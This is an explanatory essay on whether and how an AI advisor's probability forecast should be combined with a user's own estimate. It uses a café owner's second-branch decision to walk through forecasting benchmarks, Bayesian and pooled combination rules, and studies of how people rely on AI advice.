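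The probabilities themselves contributed little. In a version of the farming test with fewer samples, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's forecasts with uniform ones that favoured no value over another. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, and Gemini 1.5's from 47.5% to 45.8%. Claude 3's fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%. All of these models are now old, and a better forecaster might gain more from its own forecasts. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence for working through the possible outcomes than for having the AI supply the probabilities.

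If the café owner used DeLLMa, the 0.6 would appear in the analysis only if the owner wrote it into the background documents. The owner could at least inspect the model's list of unknowns and its rating of each. The model would also rank the outcomes. In a check on such rankings, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's preferences 68.4% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the annotators were judging outcomes by a stranger's goal, so the result doesn't show that the model's rankings would match a particular farmer's preferences.

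An AI may deserve more trust with some of these inputs than with others. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for judging the quality of what language models and people each contribute to a decision, and includes two benchmark case studies. Another study in the same journal found that AI tools came up with viable objectives, the things a decision is meant to achieve, but the overall quality fell short unless people stepped in, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025). Probabilities are a more promising input for an AI to supply, because researchers can compare them with what happens.

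### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%.

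Half of the benchmark's questions come from regular data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system had also passed the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI model had done before.

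Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

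The Forecasting Research Institute had listed the first problem among its caveats. It has to extrapolate statistically from the 2024 forecasts to today's questions, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It also wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In the summer 2026 results, published on 1 December, Wilson reports that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so chance could easily produce such a lead between equally skilled teams. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They are no longer winning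 "by a large margin", as Good Judgment wrote in July that they were.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks language models are close to the best people on social and political questions, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings in Metaculus's summer tournament support this view, with AI systems in five of the top ten places in August.

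These results come from specialised systems. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, and combines the forecasts of several models. When Alexander tried a similar product from FutureSearch, it took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Weaker systems do much worse. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of the top ten bots lost to the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08.

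Ordinary chatbots are improving too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. But if a chatbot gives a café owner an estimate of 0.25 within two seconds, without any search, that estimate may not be as good as one from Cassi.

### Forecasting with the market's answer in view

The benchmark scores also benefit from outside forecasts that the owner's AI won't have. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters are given the prediction market's or forecasting site's probability from ten days before the deadline. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, which suggests that it was mostly repeating them.

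*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares each of 527 entries with how it would have done by simply submitting the price. It finds that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters had also seen prices, so access to prices doesn't favour either side when the two are compared.

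Access to a market price matters for advice, because no market trades on the owner's second café. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. Without the price, the median score was 51.5, only slightly better than always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, while copying the price would have scored about 71.

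The baseline models lack the search tools and multi-step programs that the leading entries use, so a system like Cassi's might do much better without a market price. ForecastBench has no paired test to show how much better. A smaller test of AI forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment describes, gives some reason for caution. The *Financial Times* found that an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and that, according to the system's own explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

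### Most users are not superforecasters

The AI only has to forecast better than the owner to improve the owner's decision. Alexander reported in July that by May 2026 off-the-shelf models were approaching the Metaculus community prediction, which combines the forecasts of everyone on the site. That is a demanding standard, because combining forecasts partly cancels individual errors, and most members of a crowd do worse than the crowd. A reader commenting on an earlier ForecastBench update from the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that nearly all the leading models of six months before already beat the public's median forecast when they could use tools.

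In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news-search tool placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people. Most of the people it beat had skipped many of the questions, which may have lowered their scores. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also placed 33rd, which is slightly below average. But people who answer most of the questions in a forecasting tournament are unusually keen, and probably unusually good. A typical chatbot user is unlikely to match them on the same questions.

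The participants in these contests weren't forecasting their own affairs. People know far more about their own affairs than a member of the public knows about an election, which helps them forecast, but they also care about the outcome, which often biases their estimates. Careful questioning does little to correct for the owner's wish to have a second café. The AI has no such wish, and its 0.25 may be the only estimate the owner hears from a source that wasn't hoping for a particular answer. This is probably the best reason for the AI to give its estimate, and it holds even if the AI is no better than an average forecaster.

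### What the owner knows and the AI does not

DeLLMa forecasts only from the documents the user supplies and what the model learned in training. Other AI advisors can search the web, but a search won't reveal that a landlord has privately offered to charge the user half the usual rent. A small amount of private information like this can reverse the AI's advice.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 0.25 probability of success is odds of 1:3, and the threshold of 1/3 is odds of 1:2. A new fact multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among second cafés that succeed than among those that fail. If cheap rents are 1.5 times as common among the successes, the landlord's offer raises the odds from 1:3 to 1.5:3, or 1:2, which is exactly the threshold. Any stronger evidence would favour opening. To justify the owner's estimate of 0.6, all the private information together would have to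 multiply the odds by 4.5.

An AI with an excellent record can therefore give bad advice if it answers before asking about the rent. It should collect the facts first, as an analyst would, and then state its estimate and its assumptions. If it says "About 0.25, assuming you pay the normal rent for the area," the owner can correct the assumption. The AI still can't use what the owner knows but can't put into words, which is a reason to look at both the AI's estimate and the owner's.

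### Forecasts about what the owner might do

Most benchmark questions ask what will happen, such as who will win an election. The owner needs a conditional forecast, which is about what will happen *if* they open the café. Forecasters know less about how well AI systems do on these. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed unable to handle the concept fully. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of an ordinary intelligent person. Several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts.

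Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the owner's question, because people who open second cafés differ from those who only think about opening one. Suppose 100 owners are considering a second café. Fifty have a good manager ready and would succeed half the time. The other fifty don't, and would succeed a tenth of the time. If 40 of the first group go ahead but only 10 of the second, about 21 of the 50 new cafés would succeed, a rate of 42%.

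An AI that has read about the cafés that opened could reasonably put the chance of success, given that an owner opens, at 0.42, which is above the threshold. But if the AI knows nothing about this owner's staff, the right figure for deciding is the average for all 100 owners, 0.30, which is below the threshold. An owner who decides to open probably has a manager, but the decision doesn't provide one, so the owner needs a causal forecast of what opening would bring about.

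In this case a single question would solve the problem, since the owner knows whether there is a manager, and the answer determines whether the right number is 0.5 or 0.1. In general, the forecaster has to account for everything that affects both the choice and the result. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this by making a separate forecast for every combination of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would be absurd to ask of a human forecaster but only moderately expensive to run on an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

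Such studies are difficult because people see only the result of what they did. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, so they can compare the AI's forecast with the true effect of each choice. Success there would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to the owner's street, which doesn't have a game's fixed rules.

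### When forecasters miss a change

Forecasters with strong records can also fail when the world changes. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Alexander recounts that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of them that year at only 5%.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof that runs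 to 17.4 million lines of code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for when that problem would be solved was about 2035, and as recently as July it was in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Some of the individual forecasts behind those dates were probably out of date, since people don't always revise them.

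If an event happens, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander complains that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem.

The human forecasters made the same mistake, so the episode is a reason to trust any forecaster less when past cases are a poor guide, not a reason to prefer the user's number. Opening a second café is a far more ordinary subject than AI mathematics, and the statistics on it probably change slowly. An owner deciding whether to retrain as a programmer in 2026 would have much more reason to doubt both an AI's estimate and their own.

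In another example from Mowshowitz, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and warned that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its biggest error was to overlook the question's hint that a proof might already exist. A café owner's question contains similar hints. Someone who asks about opening a second café has presumably kept the first one going, so the failure rate for new cafés in general is likely to be too pessimistic. Claude's warning also shows that a model can sound most certain about the number it has the least basis for.

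### Whether the number contains what the AI knows

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* measured how much a model's stated probability leaves out, using four diagnosis tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received evidence about a patient and gave a probability of illness. In a separate conversation, so that neither answer could affect the other, it chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

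The researchers then trained a statistical program to predict who was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. By the main statistical test, the choices contained information missing from the probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually a modest amount. Adding the choice cut the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, but by 15.2% for Llama.

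So an owner who takes the AI's 0.25 and does the arithmetic alone would probably get most of what the AI has to offer. Asking for a recommendation instead might provide the rest, but the recommendation would also reflect the AI's view of how much a loss matters. It would be better for the AI to give its reasons with the number, so the owner can see whether something important is missing.

The models' probabilities also failed to fit together. The chance of an illness should equal the average of its chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the real frequencies did. For the café, suppose the AI's direct answer is 0.25. Asked about the manager, it gives a 0.7 chance that a good one will stay, a 0.45 chance of success in that case, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Those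 answers imply

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.345,

which is just above the threshold, while 0.25 is well below it. The AI would then be recommending both staying put and opening, depending on how the owner asked. An advisor that supplies its own number should check it for such contradictions before the owner sees it.

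## The case for using both numbers

The third position is that the advisor should get both numbers and find out why they differ. Using only one would leave out either what the AI knows about other cafés or much of what the owner knows about this one. The advisor asks for the owner's probability first, so that 0.25 can't anchor the owner's answer. Then it shows its own estimate and its reasons, and the two of them look for what explains the gap. They need a rule for combining the numbers only if part of the gap remains.

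The AI should also make its forecast before it sees the owner's. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested language models on questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already produced a forecast. Seeing that forecast first roughly halved what the models could add to it. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) found that assigning a model a different role in a medical decision can change its output, so an AI that is checking the owner's 0.6 may give a different number than it would have given from scratch. A chatbot could avoid both problems by forecasting in a separate conversation that contains the facts about the café but not the 0.6.

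### The AI's number as evidence

*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) treats an expert's probability as evidence, like a survey or a sales figure. The decision maker writes down what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to revise their own probability in light of the expert's.

The owner needs to know how much more often the AI gives a number as low as 0.25 to cafés that fail than to cafés that succeed. Suppose it does so for 40% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Hearing 0.25 then halves the owner's odds of success from 3:2 to 3:4, a probability of 0.43, and opening is still the better choice. If the figures were 60% and 15%, the odds would fall to 3:8, or 0.27, and the owner should not open. If the AI gave 0.25 to every café, its answer would be no reason to change the 0.6.

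The revised probability is still the owner's, so this Bayesian approach respects the principle that the analysis should rest on the decision maker's beliefs. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) contrasts it with the game-theoretic approach, which assumes from the start that the expert is better informed. In the Bayesian approach, the expert just announces an opinion, and the listener has to fit it consistently into what they already believe.

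Few owners could say how often an AI gives low numbers to cafés that later succeed. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, offers a shortcut for an expert who is well calibrated: multiply the expert's probability by your own, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The paper proves this for quantities such as sales, but the same sum for a yes-or-no event is simple. Success gets 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and failure gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so the combined probability of success is

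0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30) = 1/3,

which is exactly the owner's threshold.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two opinions treats them as separate pieces of evidence, which they often aren't. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes this objection to a multiplicative rule proposed by Morris, which gives the decision maker no way to allow for overlap between their own assessment and the expert's. The paper argues that calibrating the expert properly brings back the difficult judgment the rule was supposed to avoid.

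To see how much this matters, suppose that 40% of second cafés succeed, and that the owner and the AI each look into this one and arrive at 0.6. The base rate of 0.4 is odds of 2:3, and 0.6 is odds of 3:2, so each of them has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the owner has been counting passers-by and the AI has been reading about the local economy, both pieces of evidence count:

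2/3 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 3.375,

which is a probability of about 0.77. But if both have read the same favourable report on the neighbourhood, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer is still 0.6. Someone who wrongly took the opinions as independent would think the café worth about 131,000 on average, when it is worth 80,000.

The base rate also matters when they disagree. The shortcut that gave 1/3 assumes that both parties started from even odds. Suppose instead that both started from a base rate of 0.3 for an unknown café and then added separate evidence. The AI's 0.25 now reflects slightly unfavorable evidence, while the owner's 0.6 reflects strongly favorable evidence. Together they give 0.54, well above the threshold. So two people with the same pair of numbers can properly reach different conclusions, and the advisor can't tell which is right without asking what each number already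 includes.

### Averaging by a rule

When nobody can say how far the evidence overlaps, the usual fallback is to average. The simplest way is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If the AI's number has weight w,

pooled probability = (1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 0.25.

Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives 0.425. The main alternative is log-odds pooling, which converts each probability p into the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the two odds. The owner's odds are 1.5 and the AI's are 1/3, so the pooled odds are √0.5, or about 0.71, which is a probability of about 0.41. At that probability, opening is worth about +24,000.

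The two rules give nearly the same answer here, but they differ more when one of the numbers is extreme. If the AI had said 0.01, linear pooling would give 0.31 and log-odds pooling 0.11. Log-odds pooling is better if someone who says 0.01 usually has a good reason, while linear pooling is better if they are merely overconfident.

Someone has to choose the weights, but the owner doesn't need an exact figure. The decision changes from opening to staying put once the AI's weight passes about 0.73 with log-odds pooling, or about 0.76 with linear pooling. The linear threshold equals the earlier figure for how sure the owner would have to be that the AI's number was the right one, because the arithmetic is identical. With either method, the owner only has to decide whether the AI deserves roughly three times as much weight as their own judgment.

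Any average of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6, which is correct if both forecasts rest on the same evidence and too cautious if their evidence is independent. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremising, which pushes the pooled number away from 0.5. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater that makes ten forecasts of each event and combines them. Multiplying the average log-odds by √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140, for a plain average, to 0.1085. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to AI models hedging towards 0.5. The same correction would lower the café's 0.41 to 0.35, only just above the threshold, but there is little reason to think a factor that suits ten runs of an AI also suits one AI and one café owner.

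### Finding the reason for the gap

*The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, an early comparison of ways to combine experts' opinions, covers feedback and group discussion as well as formulas. Unlike a formula, discussion can reveal which number is wrong.

Suppose the AI assumed an ordinary lease and an untested manager, when the owner has a cheap lease and a manager with ten years' experience. If those advantages multiply the odds by 4.5, the AI should raise its estimate to 0.6 once the owner mentions them. But if the owner has no special advantages and had never seen the figures on how second cafés do, the owner should lower theirs to 0.25. The average of 0.41 is wrong in both cases, and in the second it leads the owner to open a café when they shouldn't.

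Sometimes the owner and the AI each have part of the answer, so choosing one number over the other loses information. The owner may have started from fifty-fifty and gone up to 0.6 because the site is good, while the AI's 0.25 is the success rate for comparable cafés on ordinary sites. A sensible estimate applies the owner's adjustment, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, to the AI's starting point, giving 1/3.

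Alur and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 498 questions. In their system, a supervising AI reads the ten forecasts, identifies where they disagree, and runs new searches to settle the disagreements, for instance by looking up a base rate. Its revision replaces the plain average only if it reports high confidence in the change. The system scored 0.1125, slightly better than the average's 0.1140. When the supervisor weighed the same forecasts without new searches, it scored 0.1168, worse than the average. The supervisors tended to give too much weight to outlying forecasts.

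The improvement is small, and these were disagreements between copies of an AI, but the comparison suggests that arguing over a gap does little good unless it turns up a fact. The owner and the AI would do better to check the rent, or find out what happened to other second branches nearby, than to keep defending 0.6 and 0.25. If that settles nothing, they can go back to the pooled number.

### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

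It may seem odd to mix a good forecast with a worse one. But a forecaster who is less accurate overall can still be right where the other is unsure. Imagine an investor looking at four cafés, of which the first two will succeed and the other two will fail:

| | Café 1 (succeeds) | Café 2 (succeeds) | Café 3 (fails) | Café 4 (fails) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.130 |
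| AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.145 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.106 |

Although the AI scores worse than the investor, the average of their probabilities scores better than either one, because the AI does well on the two cafés that the investor can't judge.

Tiwari and colleagues give the general condition. Let g be the forecast someone already has, f the new one, and y the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The weight on the new forecast that gives the lowest Brier score is

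−average[(f − g)(g − y)] / average[(f − g)²].

The best weight on the new forecast is positive when that forecast tends to differ from the old one in the direction of the outcome. A large disagreement isn't enough, since it may point the wrong way. For the investor, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.44.

One study tested four openly available models, which couldn't search for information, on 4,974 questions that had already been settled. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts. Even so, combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved the score by 3.35%. The models contributed more when the market was thin or the crowd was small. That is encouraging for combining a model's forecast with a single user's, although the study didn't include forecasts from individual users.

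Bridgewater's stronger system shows the same effect. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either. But on 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and averaging in the market price made the AI's score slightly worse, at 0.079.

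In both studies the weights came from a record of past questions. Tiwari and colleagues' method leaves the outside forecast unchanged until it has 150 settled questions to learn from. Someone who opens two cafés in a lifetime will never have such a record, so any weight on their judgment has to come from other people's results or from a guess.

### When people do the combining

An advisor that shows both numbers usually leaves the user to combine them. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI help with forecasting, run in November 2023. The 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could talk to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to act as a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base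 rates. The control group had a weaker model that didn't give forecasts.

Compared with the control group, people with the superforecasting assistant were 24% more accurate and people with the biased one were 28% more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Without one Bitcoin question that had unusual results, the gains were 41% and 29%. The biased assistant's benefit is surprising because its answer was 471% too high when the researchers asked it directly about the migrants. Talking a question through may have helped, or many people may have had so little idea of the right answer that even a poor suggestion was useful. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial doesn't isolate the cause. The trial also compared groups, not each person's estimate before and after seeing the AI's, so it provides little evidence about whether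 people held on to what they already knew.

That model is now outdated, and a more recent experiment is much smaller. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people into 26 teams, 14 of which had a language model. In those 14 teams, people's abilities predicted performance, but the models' benchmark scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and some reasoned back and forth with it. Because participants settled on these approaches themselves, the experiment can't show whether asking people to guess first would make them more accurate.

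The most detailed evidence on how people combine probabilities comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had particular chest problems. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

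The AI, an image-reading program from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards them, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and fell when it gave an intermediate one. The clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

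Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined the evidence, using this equation:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a b and d of 1, and counts the AI's evidence only for what it adds to their own. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also double counted evidence, because they acted as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs although both had looked at the same X-ray. This double counting explains how extra information could make them worse. If the café owner used the same weights, and the owner and the AI had both started from even odds, hearing the AI's 0.25 would move the owner only from 0.6 to 0.52.

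Asking for the user's probability first doesn't solve this problem. The estimates come from radiologists who judged the same patients with and without the AI, and 35 of them always gave their own probability before seeing the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the numbers better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help if the radiologist combined the two probabilities correctly. An advisor could therefore combine the two numbers itself, using a rule it shows the user.

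That creates a different problem, which Agarwal and colleagues leave for later work. People may change what they report once they know a formula will use it. If an owner wants a pooled figure of 0.6 and expects the AI to give 0.25, they can get 0.6 under equal log-odds weights by claiming to believe 0.87. This might mislead the bank, but it would mainly mislead the owner.

Results from other fields are mixed as well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperform the AI. Clark (2024) points out in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that where the AI was better, letting people make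 the final decision made the results worse.

This is a demanding comparison, since a combination can do worse than the better partner and still improve on the person alone. A café owner also doesn't know in advance which partner is better. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested old AI systems. The combinations did badly when the AI was the stronger partner, which is more likely now that newer systems forecast better.

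### When the user's number only adds noise

The argument for using both numbers could weaken as AI improves. If the AI is far more accurate than the owner, including the owner's 0.6 may just move a good estimate towards a bad one.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), AI models and people predicted how 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would rank by money raised, while the fundraising was still going on. The people were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The best investor's was 0.45, and combining that investor with Gemini gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap". *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes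 a large field experiment in retail, in which fully automated forecasts did best when they were short-term and uncertainty was high.

Combining the two numbers can go wrong partly because of how they are weighted. Suppose the AI's errors are typically a third the size of the owner's, unrelated to them, and no more often too high than too low. An equal average would have two and a half times the AI's mean squared error. But giving the owner's number a weight of 0.1 would make the mean squared error 10% lower than the AI's alone, so even a much less accurate opinion can improve the estimate slightly. With that weight, the café's pooled probability is about 0.28, and the owner should stay put.

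In the same example, even that small benefit disappears once the correlation between their errors reaches 1/3, when the best weight on the owner's number falls to zero. A correlation that high is likely when both work from the same information. On the Kickstarter task, the people and the models read the same standardised summaries, so the investors had no private information to contribute. Conversely, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* argues that a weak forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a strong one who repeats what they already say.

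Most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI, but their judgments still added useful information. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition than to those who didn't, even without seeing the AI's number. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

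Private information stays useful however accurate the AI becomes, as long as it bears on the outcome and the AI doesn't have it. The user's number doesn't always stay useful, though. Once the owner has told the AI about the landlord's offer, a good AI can probably judge its effect better than the owner can, and averaging in the 0.6 would count the offer twice. The number is still useful for what the owner can't put into words, such as a sense of whether the new manager gets on with the staff. Csaszar and colleagues expect the trap to matter less where information is richer or where the result depends heavily on what the forecaster does next. Both are true of the second café, since the owner will be running it.

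The owner's hopes are private too, but they aren't evidence. If the 0.6 rests mostly on them, a pool that includes it will also be too high. The AI can check by asking what the owner knows that would make this café do better than most. If the owner mentions the lease, the manager and the queue outside the first café, the AI has reasons to revise its 0.25. It has much less reason to do so if the owner can only say that it feels right, though the owner may still have noticed something real.

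## What people do when an AI gives them a number

Showing the café owner the AI's 0.25 helps only if the owner uses it well. The owner could treat it as evidence and move away from 0.6 according to how good the AI's forecasts are, adopt it outright, or ignore it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people hand their reasoning over to an AI. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Those experiments used reasoning problems, and most research on AI advice likewise deals with choices or yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities.

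### How far someone moves

The usual measure of an estimate's influence is the weight of advice, which compares how far a person moved with how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the owner starts at 0.6, sees the AI's 0.25 and settles on 0.46, the weight is

(0.46 − 0.6) / (0.25 − 0.6) = 0.4.

A weight of 0 means the owner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the owner adopted it. The weight is above 1 if the owner overshoots the AI's number and below 0 if the owner moves away from it. An owner who combined evidence the way the radiologists in the earlier experiment did would move only to 0.52, a weight of about 0.23.

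With a weight of 0.4, the owner still opens the café. As in linear pooling, the decision changes only when the weight reaches about 0.76.

The weight doesn't show whether the owner changed their estimate by the right amount. A weight of 0.4 is too low if the AI forecasts much better than the owner and already has all the facts. It is too high if the AI doesn't know about the cheap lease. The measure also becomes erratic when the owner's first estimate is close to the AI's. If the AI had said 0.58, an owner who went from 0.6 to 0.57 would have a weight of 1.5 for a change of three percentage points.

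Nobody can calculate the weight for a user who never gave a first estimate. Suppose an owner sees the AI's estimate of 0.25 before giving their own, then says 0.4. If they would otherwise have said 0.6, the weight is 0.57. If they would have said 0.4 anyway, it is 0, and if they would have said 0.3, they have moved away from the AI. The final number is the same in each case, so an advisor that shows its estimate first can't measure how much it influenced this user.

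### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish both from trust. Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is a behavior that can have other causes, such as wanting to save time. A survey finding that people distrust AI therefore doesn't show that they ignore its advice.

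How often people agree with an AI doesn't measure how often they follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Suppose an AI gives two investors yes-or-no advice on 100 cafés and is correct about 70 of them. Each investor follows the advice 80 times. One follows all 70 correct recommendations and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, and so chooses correctly on 90 cafés. The other follows 50 of the correct ones and all 30 wrong ones, and chooses correctly on only 50. People can also agree with an AI without being influenced by it, if they would have given the same answer anyway.

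*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses measures that avoid these problems. It records each person's answer before and after the advice and counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The first measure is how often people switched when the AI was right, and a low score means under-reliance. The second is how often people kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, and a low score means over-reliance. Like the weight of advice, both measures require people to answer before they see the advice.

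These definitions need adjusting for probabilities, because one outcome can't show that the AI's 0.25 or the owner's 0.6 was wrong. Over-relying on a probability means giving it more weight than its track record and the user's own information justify, and under-relying means giving it less.

### The pull of a random number

A trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, shows how strongly the anchors that decision analysts guard against can affect estimates. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in the UK and the US who answered questions designed to trigger well-known biases. One question asked how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900). Participants first said whether the figure was above or below a number they were told was random, which was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest.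 Among people with no AI help, the median answer was about 24,000 higher for those who had seen 50,000.

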